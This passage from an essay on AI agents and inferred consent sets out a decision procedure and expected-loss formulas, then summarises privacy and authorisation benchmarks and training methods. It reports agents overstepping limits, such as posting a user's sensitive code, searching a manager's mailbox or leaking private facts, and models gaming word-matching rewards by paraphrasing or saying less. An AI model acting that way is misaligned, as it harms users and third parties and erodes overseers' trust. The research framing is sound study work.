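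The dilemma is a little too simple, because evidence can support an answer without making it explicit. In the kidney experiment, the small neural network predicted new choices from 20 earlier ones, and a relative reading the same 20 might not have spotted the pattern. But those 20 choices were direct answers to very similar questions. Marchegiani's argument is much stronger against predictions from posts and emails, which seldom bear so directly on the decision.

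Developers can avoid much of the problem by asking people while they can still answer. National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version of the predictor that learns what matters to someone by taking them through structured scenarios. Earp and colleagues also welcome the suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve. Once the person has approved it, doctors can follow that decision instead of a prediction.

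### Why most agents lack this excuse

Even supporters of the P4 do not claim its output is consent. Earp and colleagues want it to inform surrogates and doctors, who would remain responsible for the decision. Using a prediction this way is reasonable in S's situation because she cannot answer, someone has to decide anyway, and the aim is to do what she would have wanted. Ana's requests lack at least two of these features.

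| | S's treatment | Health profile for the insurer | Voice clone for the agency | Ana's second restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone ask the affected person? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually within minutes |
| Does someone have to decide without her? | Yes, since continuing and stopping are both decisions | No, the insurer can ask her for her records | No, the agency can hire someone else | No, though she may lose the table |
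| Whose wishes is the decision meant to serve? | S's | The insurer's | The agency's | Ana's |

The alternatives also determine how accurate a prediction needs to be. A predictor that is right 70 per cent of the time may be worth consulting at S's bedside, because her relatives might do no better. But an agent can usually ask the person, which is far more reliable and can also get their actual consent.

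Being unable to ask someone does not by itself justify relying on a prediction of their consent. If Ana had died, the advertising agency could not ask her about the voice clone, but it still wouldn't have to make the advert. A deadline is also a weak reason if the agency set it, or if missing it would harm only the agency.

The purpose of a prediction matters because predictors of this kind may depart from what a person would actually say. Earp and colleagues want theirs to follow a patient's deeper values, so, like Enoch, they would not let a morbid fear of needles rule out treatment. That is defensible when the only purpose is to treat the patient as she would wish. But an agent working for the agency could use the same reasoning to dismiss Ana's likely refusal as shyness.

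An agent occasionally faces all three conditions. Suppose Ana is under anaesthetic when an airline cancels her flight home, and her agent has half an hour to accept a seat on a later flight. Nobody can ask her in time, doing nothing would lose the seat, and the agent is trying to get her home as she would want. If she has told it to manage her travel, it can reasonably use her past bookings to choose. When she wakes, it should tell her what it chose, so that she can change the flight if that is still possible.

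## When should an agent act, ask or refuse?

Ana's agent chose her flight alone because she was under anaesthetic. Usually an agent can reach the affected person, so it can ask her as well as act or refuse. Six questions, taken in order, help it decide:

1. Does this use need consent? If the law or a settled norm clearly allows it without consent, the agent can go ahead and record that as its reason. If the use would be wrong even with consent, the agent refuses. If it can't tell, it assumes that the use needs consent.
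2. Whose consent does it need? The user can agree only for herself.
3. What did the person's earlier act cover? If it covers the new use, the agent goes on to questions 4 and 5. If it doesn't, there is no consent to rely on, and the agent skips to question 6.
4. Was the earlier act free and informed? A box that someone left ticked fails this test, and the agent again skips to question 6.
5. Has the consent lapsed, or has the person withdrawn it? If she has withdrawn it, the agent stops. If it has lapsed, the agent goes to question 6. Otherwise it can act.
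6. What happens if the agent wrongly infers that she would agree? The agent weighs the likely harm against the cost of asking, except for acts that need actual consent.

Prediction comes last because a good guess about what Ana would say is no help if the permission has to come from her sister.

In the keyboard sale, for example, Matt Robb's "Allow Always" setting did not cover the late-night visit, so Muse should have gone from question 3 to question 6 and asked him.

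### How sure an agent has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the person would agree, *h* the harm if the agent acts when she would have refused, and *c* the burden of asking her, including any delay. Setting *c* to 1 lets us measure harm in interruptions. She would answer ten questions to prevent an act with a harm of 10.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*h*. If it asks, the loss is *c*, assuming that she answers carefully and the agent does what she says. Acting therefore beats asking only if

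(1 − *p*)*h* < *c*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *c*/*h*.

| Harm if she would have refused (*h*, with *c* = 1) | Acting beats asking only if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |

The higher thresholds are almost impossible to justify with evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that someone refuses less than once in a thousand times, an agent would need about 3,000 comparable requests with no refusals. Even the most confident predictions in the study by Wu and colleagues were right only about 94 per cent of the time. If that figure held for predictions of a "yes", an agent could justify acting only when the harm is about 18 or less. For anything worse, it should nearly always ask.

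Refusing can also leave a person worse off, because she may have wanted the thing done. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, denies that being unhelpful is ever trivially "safe". If *p* is the probability that she wants the thing done and *b* is the benefit she would lose, refusing without asking has an expected loss of *pb*. It is better than asking only if *pb* is less than *c*, the loss from asking. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 1, *p* must be below 0.10. For example, an agent doesn't need to ask Ana before refusing to email her bank password to a stranger, because she is very unlikely to want that.

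If the agent can't ask, acting is better than refusing when *p* is above *h*/(*h* + *b*). If the harm *h* and the benefit *b* are both 10, the threshold for acting falls from 0.90, when the agent can ask, to 0.50, when it can't. Anyone who wants the action done therefore has a reason to claim that the person is unreachable. Before accepting that claim, an agent should try to contact her and check whether the deadline can move.

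All of this assumes that the same person would bear both the inconvenience of asking and the harm of a mistake. When Ana's agent books a restaurant, she is interrupted if it asks and may have information disclosed against her wishes if it doesn't, so it makes sense to compare the two. If the advertising agency clones her voice, asking inconveniences the agency, but a mistake harms Ana. Subtracting one from the other would let the agency's convenience count against her rights.

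### Where the calculation has to stop

Some acts need actual consent, however likely the person is to agree. A surgeon who is certain that a conscious patient would accept an operation still has to ask her. The formula does not account for this because it treats information as the only benefit of asking.

One reply is to add a term, *w*, for the wrong of not asking, which the person suffers even if she would have said yes. Acting is then better than asking only if (1 − *p*)*h* + *w* is less than *c*. If *w* is greater than *c*, asking is better even when she is certain to say yes. This accounts for the colleague who would gladly lend you his book but resents your taking it without asking. When you wake a sleeping train passenger at the last stop, *w* is close to zero.

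But this version still puts a price on the person's right to decide. If waiting for Ana's answer would cost the agency a campaign worth millions, *c* could be large enough to outweigh *w*, and the formula would approve the clone. Most people would think the agency's potential profit gives it no claim at all on her voice. An agent therefore needs to stop calculating, and get express consent, in any of these cases:

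- The use needs consent from someone other than the user.
- It involves a person's body, intimate life, voice or likeness.
- It commits the user to something serious or hard to reverse that she has not authorised, such as a loan or a stranger's visit to her home.
- The person has refused, or has said that she wants the agent to ask.

If the agent cannot get an answer in these cases, it should not go ahead. Emergencies rarely conflict with this rule, because the first question covers most of them. For example, nobody needs an unconscious stranger's consent to call an ambulance.

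Fixed rules like these will sometimes give a silly result. A daughter who wants her father's cloned voice to sing in a surprise birthday video would have to spoil the surprise by asking him. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but they accept that rules make more sense when mistakes are severe, judgment may be unreliable, or flexibility would invite manipulation. Voice cloning meets all three conditions, since a fraudster could tell the same birthday story.

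OpenAI has adopted a related principle for users' own decisions in its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its GPT models, which it revised on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on helping people think through a choice they may regret. The model may raise things the user has overlooked, but it may not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

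### Too many questions

People who see dozens of approval requests a day soon stop reading them. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warned that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically.

To add this to the formula, let *q* be the chance that she doesn't read a request properly and approves something she would have refused. The expected loss from asking is then *c* + (1 − *p*)*qh*. Suppose an act has a harm of 1,000 and the chance that she would agree to it is 99 per cent.

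| What the agent does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 10 |
| Asks an attentive user (*q* = 0.05) | 1.5 |
| Asks a weary user (*q* = 0.5) | 6 |

Asking is still best when users are tired of prompts, but it prevents less than half as much loss as when they aren't. A company could misuse this result by wearing people out with prompts and then arguing that prompts don't work. It would be better to save questions for decisions that matter, so that people still read them.

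An agent can also ask one question that covers many actions. Suppose Ana's agent expects to book fifty restaurants over the next few years, and she would give the same answer about her phone number each time. Asking her now would settle all fifty bookings. If the harm of each unwanted disclosure is 10, the threshold for acting without asking rises from 0.90 to 0.998.

The 2025 Model Spec gave an example of asking once at the start of a task. A user tells the assistant to plan a business trip to London and book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant sends one message asking the user to confirm the dates, the hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for completing the bookings. The user can then ignore the individual bookings unless something falls outside those limits. A similar message to Robb could have asked when Muse was allowed to reveal his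 address and whether he wanted to approve each pickup.

Some products let people set such limits permanently. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users of dots, the company's always-on agents, define what the agents can do on their own. They can set "Custom Rules", and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

### Between acting and asking

An agent can often avoid the question of consent by sharing less information. If a restaurant's form has an optional field for a phone number, the agent can leave it blank. If an employer asks why a user needs Thursday off, her agent can write that she has an appointment without naming the clinic. Sharing less reduces *h* and sometimes removes the need for consent.

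An agent can also do the part of a task that is easy to reverse and wait for approval before doing the rest. Muse could have negotiated a price for the keyboard and told the buyer that the seller still had to confirm the time and place. In another example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete old promotional emails. The recommended response is to show her the list of newsletters first and suggest archiving the emails instead, so she can recover any she needs. She asked the assistant to delete them, but she probably hadn't thought about which emails might be lost by mistake.

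An agent can also act, tell the user immediately and let her undo the action. This works for a calendar entry or a booking with free cancellation. Suppose the harm of a mistake is 50 and the chance that she would agree is 95 per cent. Acting silently then has an expected loss of 2.5. If she would notice a message and undo the mistake in time four times out of five, the loss falls to 0.5, plus perhaps 0.2 for having to read the message. The total is less than the loss of 1 from asking first.

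These figures depend on whether undoing the action removes the harm. For example, an agent can cancel a restaurant booking, but it can't make a buyer forget an address it has shared. The 2025 Model Spec preferred actions that the assistant can reverse itself to those that the user has to reverse. An undo option is of little use if the user has to go through several menus and make a phone call.

If a person doesn't object to an agent's message, the agent still has no evidence that she agreed, only that she may have seen it. The agent should record that it notified her and received no objection. Acting unless someone objects is also much fairer to a user who chose that arrangement than to a stranger who would have to watch for notices from agents she has never heard of.

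### When consent ends

A person can withdraw consent by saying so, and an agent should need less evidence of withdrawal than of consent. If Ana tells her agent to "leave the restaurant thing for now", she might mean the booking or the sharing of her number. The agent should pause both and ask which she meant, because it can resume either one later.

Ana's withdrawal applies from the moment she gives it. It doesn't make the agent's earlier actions wrongful, but continuing to keep or use what the agent collected needs its own justification. The agent also has to pass the instruction on to any sub-agents. Under the 2025 Model Spec, an assistant that delegated work had to make sure its sub-agents respected any later change, including an order to stop. If Ana asks whether her number is gone, the agent has to answer accurately. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026)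 explains that the October 2026 revision forbids GPT from claiming that something has been deleted or forgotten when it doesn't know.

Consent can also lapse without anyone withdrawing it. The 2025 version required every grant of autonomy to have a time limit, after which the assistant had to stop until the user confirmed a new one. Time limits guard well against forgotten permissions, but noticing when circumstances have changed is often more important. KIberblick describes an example from the new version in which an agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks her before paying one whose bank details have changed. She agreed to pay a particular supplier, and the new details may mean that someone else would get the money.

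KIberblick also reports that GPT should not turn a one-off request into a standing preference unless the user says so. Ana's permission for one restaurant was a one-off, so it ended with that booking, though it is still evidence of what she might say next time.

An earlier refusal can also be out of date. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) describes a user who once told GPT not to let her order sweets on impulse and now asks for a lava cake. The Model Spec treats both ordering the cake straight away and refusing as mistakes. GPT should ask whether she wants to make an exception or wait a little before deciding. Her new request is explicit, but she made the earlier one because she expected to be tempted.

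Deleting a post is less clear than saying "stop". The author may regret the post, or she may be clearing out old ones without caring who quotes them. If an agent was relying on the post as evidence of consent, it should treat the deletion as a withdrawal, because the doubt is now serious and the agent can ask her. If the use never needed her consent, deletion alone does not forbid it, just as a minister can't stop reporters from quoting an announcement by deleting it.

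Many agents work from saved copies of posts, so they won't notice a deletion unless they look for one. Shortly before using a post, an agent should check that the original is still up and that the account is still public. This takes a few seconds and doesn't interrupt anyone.

### Friends and colleagues

A user who connects her inbox to an agent can consent to it reading her own messages, but she can't consent on behalf of everyone who wrote to her. Requiring permission from every sender would make email assistants unusable, so the agent should consider what senders would expect. People who write to a colleague expect her to read the message, search for it later and perhaps have an assistant help with the reply. An agent can do those things without the senders' consent, provided that it doesn't send their messages anywhere they wouldn't expect.

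Suppose a colleague writes that he will miss Friday's meeting because he is having a biopsy. The user's agent can move the meeting and tell the others that he is unavailable. It shouldn't mention the biopsy, even if the user has told it to "explain why" and wouldn't mind everyone knowing. It could suggest a message that leaves out the reason, or ask the user to check with the colleague. If the user then asks for a summary of every colleague's health problems over the past year, the agent should refuse, because that would be a new use of their information, which the user has no right to approve for them.

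Askell and colleagues usefully distinguish "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests matter even though Claude isn't working for them. They also say Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions within her own life and purview. A friend's secret may fall outside that purview even if it is in the user's inbox.

Some material belongs to several people. If a holiday photograph shows four friends, one of them cannot agree on behalf of the rest to have an image generator put all four in a new scene. Cropping the picture may be simpler than asking everyone. In other cases, the user already has the information and the agent barely changes it. The 2025 Model Spec allowed an assistant to turn an alumni directory supplied by a user into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. Sending an advert to every number would be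 a different use, and having the directory would not justify it.

### What developers' rules require

The Model Spec and Claude's constitution guide how developers train their models, but neither guarantees how a model will behave. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

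The 2025 Model Spec told the assistant to withhold private or sensitive information about people even if it was available somewhere on the internet. For example, the assistant could give a user the mayor's office number but not her personal one. The 2026 version refers to contextual integrity by name. KIberblick recounts an example in which a user has told GPT that she is pregnant, and GPT must not reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues. The constitution's distinction between principals and third parties leaves more to Claude's judgment because it doesn't by itself determine how much weight a third party's privacy should have.

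OpenAI's 2025 rule on authorisation was as strict as the court's in *Mohr*, the case of the surgeon who operated on the wrong ear. OpenAI required an assistant to stay within the agreed scope even if going beyond it seemed to be in the user's best interest. Jenkins and colleagues say that unless such limits are explicit, organisations can't measure compliance or identify when an agent has gone too far.

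Askell and colleagues ask Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If Claude is fixing one bug and notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. This instruction is more flexible than a written scope, but sensible people could disagree about what counts as too liberal.

OpenAI has also moved some way towards relying on its models' judgment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment for situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. But under the new version, GPT has to keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference can't override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. Some defaults also change only on request. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that a user can ask GPT to argue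 from a particular perspective, but GPT shouldn't infer that she wants this from what it thinks she would like to hear.

日本時事新聞 reports that GPT needs explicit and specific permission before causing side effects that would burden the user well beyond what her request implies, or harm others beyond what social norms allow. The revision moved this rule from "Root", which nobody can override, to "User", which a user can override with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may matter little in practice because users could already authorise a lot.

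The change matters more when the side effects fall on someone else, because the user would then be permitting harm to another person. Other rules limit such permission. Mowshowitz notes that the new description of the Root level puts more emphasis on preventing exposure of private personal information.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. The changed bank details are a fair example, since almost anyone would want to be asked. It is harder to decide whether saying yes to one restaurant counts as consent to another.

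### Ana's four requests

| Question | Newsletter quotation | Insurer's health profile | Voice clone | Second restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it need consent? | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whose? | Nobody's | Ana's, and that of any relatives it covers | Ana's | Ana's |
| What did her earlier act cover? | Reading, replying and, by custom, brief quotation | Reading and replying | Listening to her talks | One booking, now over |
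| Was it free and informed? | Not needed | Not about a profile | Not about cloning | Yes, for that booking |
| Has it lapsed, or has she withdrawn it? | Check that the post is still up | There was no consent to withdraw | There was no consent to withdraw | It lapsed after the booking |
| What if the inference is wrong? | Unwanted attention | Higher premiums or no cover | Her voice sells something she dislikes | An unwanted call |
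| Result | Act | Refuse | Ask | Act, then tell her |

The newsletter's agent can quote Ana's post unless she has deleted it or the forum bars quotation. In those cases it should ask her or leave the quotation out. Asking may be courteous even when it isn't necessary, because the quotation will lead more people to associate her name with diabetes.

The insurer's agent should refuse to build the profile from Ana's posts. Asking her permission wouldn't solve the problem, because an applicant who fears losing her cover can't refuse freely, and she can't consent for her relatives. The agent can offer to draft questions for the application form instead. It also shouldn't pass the profiling to another agent. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec bars GPT from getting round a prohibition through delegation or indirect action.

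The advertising agency's agent should write to Ana with the details of the campaign and wait for her answer. It shouldn't make a short sample in her voice to help her decide, because that would already be a clone. She could learn nearly as much from a recording of the script in a stock voice. If she says no or doesn't reply, the agency can hire an actor.

Ana's own agent can give the second restaurant her phone number. The decision concerns only her own affairs, and she asked for the table knowing that restaurants often want a number. If she would answer three questions to avoid one unwanted call, the threshold is about 0.67, and her earlier yes and her wish for the table probably put *p* well above that. The agent should ask first if she told it to check with her next time, or if the restaurant also wants to send her offers. When it confirms the booking, it can tell her that it shared the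 number and ask whether to do the same for other restaurants.

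## How do current models judge consent, and how can they be trained?

An agent can apply the six questions only if its model can tell what a past act covered and whom a new use affects. Most tests of these abilities measure whether a model discloses the right information to the right people. They only partly test inferred consent, because a disclosure can be appropriate even when nobody has agreed to it. Newer tests come closer by checking whether agents do more than their users authorised.

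### Disclosure tests

ConfAIde, a test from 2024, gave models short written scenarios. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, now an old model, inappropriately revealed private information 39 per cent of the time. PrivacyLens, also from 2024, tests agents. It gives a model the record of a task in progress, such as emails the agent has already read, and examines the message the model sends next. Models that could state a privacy norm when asked about it often broke it when carrying out an instruction.

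Newer models still do badly on PrivacyLens. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 leaked information in 40 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51 per cent. But the test counts some information that the user asked the agent to share as a leak. In one case, a user asks her agent to send a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation, and the labels mark both the dates she is free and her partner's family medical history as sensitive. She can plainly authorise sharing the dates, but sharing the medical history may need her partner's agreement, and the labels don't distinguish between the two.

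CIMemories tests assistants that remember their users. The assistant's memory holds about 147 facts about each of ten invented people, and the assistant writes to recipients such as a landlord or a loan officer on their behalf. To decide which facts belonged in which message, Mireshghallah's team had GPT-5 play three kinds of person, from very private to unconcerned about privacy, and kept a label only when all three agreed. Over five attempts at each task, GPT-5 revealed, at least once, 25 per cent of the facts it should have withheld, and Qwen-3 32B revealed 69 per cent. GPT-4o revealed only 15 per cent, but it also left out more than half of the information its messages needed.

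The total number of leaks grows as people use an assistant more. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had wrongly revealed 0.1 per cent of such facts after one task and 9.6 per cent after forty. It usually chose the right subject but included too much detail. In messages to a financial aid office, for example, it gave 82 per cent of the financial facts the office needed and 14 per cent of those the office didn't need.

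When Tamber's team repeated the test with new labels, GPT-5.5 revealed just 2.6 per cent. This figure may overstate the progress, because GPT-5.5 had also written the labels, so the test partly measured whether it agreed with itself. Some of the labels were odd; according to one, an employee explaining her productivity to a review committee needed to mention that she had not missed a day since becoming sober.

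In PrivacyAlign, Tamber and colleagues showed 599 people pairs of messages that agents had written, and asked whether each message leaked something sensitive or left out something relevant. They then used these answers to guide two models that judged new messages on 200 test cases.

| Model | Leaks | Leaks when told to protect privacy | Neither leaks nor omits when told to protect privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
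| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 14.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 22.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 30.3% | 47.9% |

In one case, GPT-5.5 had to request a grant for a community health fair and told the funder the organisation's current account balance. The team kept only scenarios in which a model had already leaked something, so these rates are higher than in ordinary use.

A low leak rate per task can still mean frequent leaks over a week. In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) built a test called PrivacyBench from 986 sequences of about six tasks each, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Every sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 89.5 per cent of tasks without a leak, but only 52.9 per cent of whole sequences. If leaks were independent across six tasks, the expected figure would be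 about 51 per cent (0.895 to the sixth power). For every model, at least 85 per cent of leaks occurred in tasks where the agent had done what the user wanted, so a satisfied user might never notice.

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* likewise reports that turning static privacy tests into live environments for agents reveals substantially higher risks.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

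The closest test to inferred consent is AuthorizationBench, from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It is based on 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Each of its 286 tasks has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions the user did not authorise. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix, but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. Permission to read the forum did not include permission to post there, much as Matt Robb's permission to answer buyers did not include inviting one to his home.

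The team ran every task on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, at low and high reasoning effort and with three kinds of agent software. The agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for one GPT-5.6 Sol set-up to 26.6 per cent for one GLM 5.3 set-up. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.3 per cent at low effort, 19.1 at high).

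In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5 per cent of runs) than when the environment contained malicious instructions (17.6 per cent). Developers have worked hard to make models resist such instructions, which may explain some of the gap. An agent that ignores malicious instructions in an email may still delete a user's old files because she asked it to tidy a folder.

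Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. The difference remained after the team adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and subject area. Asking may not have caused the difference, because some tasks may make both the limits and the need for a question more obvious. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, which a busy person might not do.

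*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 648 cases, each with a permitted way to finish the task and a tempting shortcut that breaks a rule or an unstated professional norm. For example, an agent writing a follow-up email might already have the contact details it needs but search a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92 per cent of tasks and overstepped in 57 per cent of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3 per cent of runs, but this is weak evidence of restraint because it completed just 27 per cent of tasks.

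Cao and colleagues built a temptation to overstep into every case, so the 57 per cent rate does not apply to everyday use. Reviewers also found a workable permitted route in only 70 per cent of a sample of twenty cases. Still, for 86 per cent of the analysed tasks, at least one run by one of eight models succeeded without overstepping, so few tasks can have forced agents to overstep.

Models overstep more when instructions are vague. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on requests written at three levels of precision, with the same data needed at each level. The models kept almost perfectly to what the precise requests needed, but with vague requests they used about 2.7 times as many data tools as necessary. The standard for what was necessary was deliberately strict, since a user who asks "how are my finances?" may want more than one balance. Still, the models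 treated vagueness as permission, when it is usually a reason to look at less or ask the user.

These tests score what agents do, but not whether they give the right reason for it. An agent could quote Ana's post properly, wrongly record that she had consented, and still pass.

### Rewarding a model for what it leaves out

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained models to make better decisions about sharing personal information. They began with a prompt that tells a model to decide, before answering, whether sharing each piece of information is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes its higher-scoring answers more likely.

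The dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a dataset built from combinations of a message type, a subject area such as healthcare or family, and one of three transmission principles: confidentiality, proportionality or consent. GPT-4 turned these combinations into 729 short cases and labelled the information in each as "required" or "restricted". The training set had 590 cases. No real person stated what they had agreed to, even in the cases about consent.

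The reward is simple:

reward = (share of required items included) − (share of restricted items included)

An answer in the wrong format scores −1. Suppose Ana's agent is booking a table. Her name and party size are required, and her diabetes and home address are restricted.

| What the message contains | Reward |
|---|---|
| Name and party size | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Name, party size and diabetes | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
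| All four | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| None of them | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The best message gets the highest score, but a message that reveals everything scores the same as an empty one. The reward also doesn't account for asking permission. An agent that asked "May I tell them about your diabetes?" would score −0.5, because the program that checks for restricted words would find one.

Training still helped. The share of test answers that included everything required and nothing restricted rose from 30 to 48 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and from 24.5 to 73 per cent for Mistral-7B. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, which has longer cases and more tool use. There, 52 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's helpful answers leaked information before any changes, compared with 46 per cent with the reasoning prompt and 34 per cent after training.

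Matching words is a crude way to detect a disclosure. Tamber's team found that in 37 of the 729 cases, the scoring both rewarded and penalised some of the same text, such as "250 attendees". A model can also avoid the penalty by paraphrasing. In the example from KC and colleagues, the chatbot might have earned full marks because it never wrote "cancer", even though it mentioned regular hospital follow-ups.

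The gains shrink when a model handles a long memory. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a model trained with Lan's method had wrongly revealed about 21 per cent of the relevant facts in CIMemories after 48 tasks, compared with 26 per cent for the untrained model. A newer method that trains a model on improved versions of its own outputs kept the figure below 5 per cent.

### Training on human labels

Tamber and colleagues replaced the word matching with the judgements they had collected. During training, a judge model reads people's comments on two earlier answers to the same request, then uses those comments to compare the new answers. The team also trained a separate reward model on the labels, and this model scored answers without seeing any comments. The choice of reward made a big difference to the results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, another small model.

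| Reward used in training | Leaks | Omits something relevant | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Lan's word matching | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge that reads the human comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Much of the apparent progress in the second and third rows came from the models saying less. The team had expected this and took points off answers less than half as long as the examples, but a long message can still lack a fact the recipient needs. The judge that read people's comments did better, probably because the comments explained which facts mattered, but two-thirds of its model's answers still leaked or omitted something.

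Bystanders supplied the labels by judging invented scenarios. They could say whether a disclosure looked wrong to them, but not whether the person concerned had agreed to it.

### Planning each disclosure

PrivacyFlow improves an agent's decisions without retraining its model. Staab and colleagues make the agent plan what it will share before it sends anything:

1. It rates how sensitive each item is and looks for information about to leave its original setting, such as a family matter heading for a public post.
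2. It divides the task into steps and labels every item it plans to use with the person it concerns, who created it and why, and whether the task needs it. It also notes what each recipient already knows.
3. It simulates what each recipient could work out from the new information.
4. It compares each flow with the norms of the original setting and checks whether anyone has authorised sharing other people's information.
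5. It decides to go ahead, stop or ask the user. It can also revise the plan by leaving an item out, making it less precise or masking it.

A separate copy of the model then carries out the approved plan. The simulation in step 3 catches leaks that a search for sensitive words would miss. In a pilot study, a meeting agenda mentioned departures from procedure and steps to correct them, which was enough to reveal a confidential audit to the manager under investigation.

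PrivacyFlow cut the share of tasks with a leak by 53 to 80 per cent across six models. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 82 per cent of sequences without a leak, up from 52 per cent. Simply telling models to protect privacy barely helped, and made Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly worse. However, PrivacyFlow's planning made Gemini take almost four times as long and lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average score for completing tasks from 0.90 to 0.72.

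Of 200 remaining failures that the team examined in Gemini's runs, 90 per cent started in the first two steps, when the agent rated the information or chose what to include. Some were mistakes about consent. In one, a customs broker asked broadly for technical specifications, and the agent took the request as authorisation to send a secret formula, although a recipient's request shows only that the recipient wants the information.

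PrivacyFlow's option to ask the user has a similar weakness. PrivacyFlow blocks high-risk disclosures about other people, but in less serious cases it treats the user's approval as "informed consent" even if the information is about someone else.

### A proposed training set for inferred consent

A training set for inferred consent could consist of paired cases that differ in a single fact. A model can't get both cases right by reacting to a word such as "diabetes" that appears in both. Nobody has tested this design, but parts of it have precedents. AuthorizationBench uses matched pairs to compare kinds of pressure, and *OverAct* changes only the wording of a request.

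| Fact that changes | First case | Second case | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A newsletter quotes Ana's post in an article about living with diabetes | A drug company quotes it in an advert | Act becomes ask |
| Recipient | Ana has let her agent give restaurants her number, and a restaurant asks for it | The restaurant's marketing partner asks for it | Act becomes ask |
| Age of the post | Ana wrote it last month | Ana wrote it at fifteen | Unclear, so ask people in her position |
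| Banner design | Ana ticked an empty box to receive offers | The box was already ticked | Express consent becomes no consent |
| Something irrelevant | The restaurant serves Greek food | It serves Thai food | Nothing |

The last row matters as much as the others because, if every changed fact in the training set also changed the answer, a model could learn to treat any difference as a reason to doubt consent. It would then ask Ana about every new restaurant, even after she had given it general permission.

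Each case should have three labels: whether the person consented, whether the use is allowed without consent, and whether the agent should act, ask or refuse. A single label for "appropriate" would reward an agent that quotes someone correctly but records consent they never gave. With separate labels, the agent would earn credit for the quotation and lose some for the false record of consent.

The people affected should supply as many of the consent labels as possible. Researchers could recruit volunteers, show them their own old posts and permissions, and describe a new use. A volunteer can say whether she would object, what she thought she was agreeing to at the time, and whether she would want an agent to ask. But "I wouldn't mind" is hypothetical consent, so it can't establish whether she actually consented. Labelling that also requires a record of what she was asked, what she could see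 and what she did.

Volunteers for a study like this are probably more comfortable with sharing than most people, so a model trained on their answers might predict too few objections. Researchers could partly correct for this by paying well and recruiting people who have complained about misuse of their data. They should also test the model on people and settings that were not in its training data, and keep both cases in a pair together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a model could score well on one case by memorising the other during training.

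### When finishing the task pays too well

Developers usually reward agents for completing tasks, which can teach agents to assume people have consented when they haven't. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and loses 5 for an unauthorised disclosure, but the grader catches only one such disclosure in ten. The expected penalty is 0.5 points. Disclosing information without consent then increases the agent's expected score whenever it raises the chance of finishing by more than 50 percentage points, as it would if the agent could finish only by disclosing the information.

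*OverAct* describes the same incentive as a threshold. Let *θ* be the chance that a task needs a certain piece of data, *m* the cost of missing data it needs, and *u* the cost of fetching data it doesn't. Fetching the data then has the lower expected cost whenever

*θ* > *u*/(*u* + *m*).

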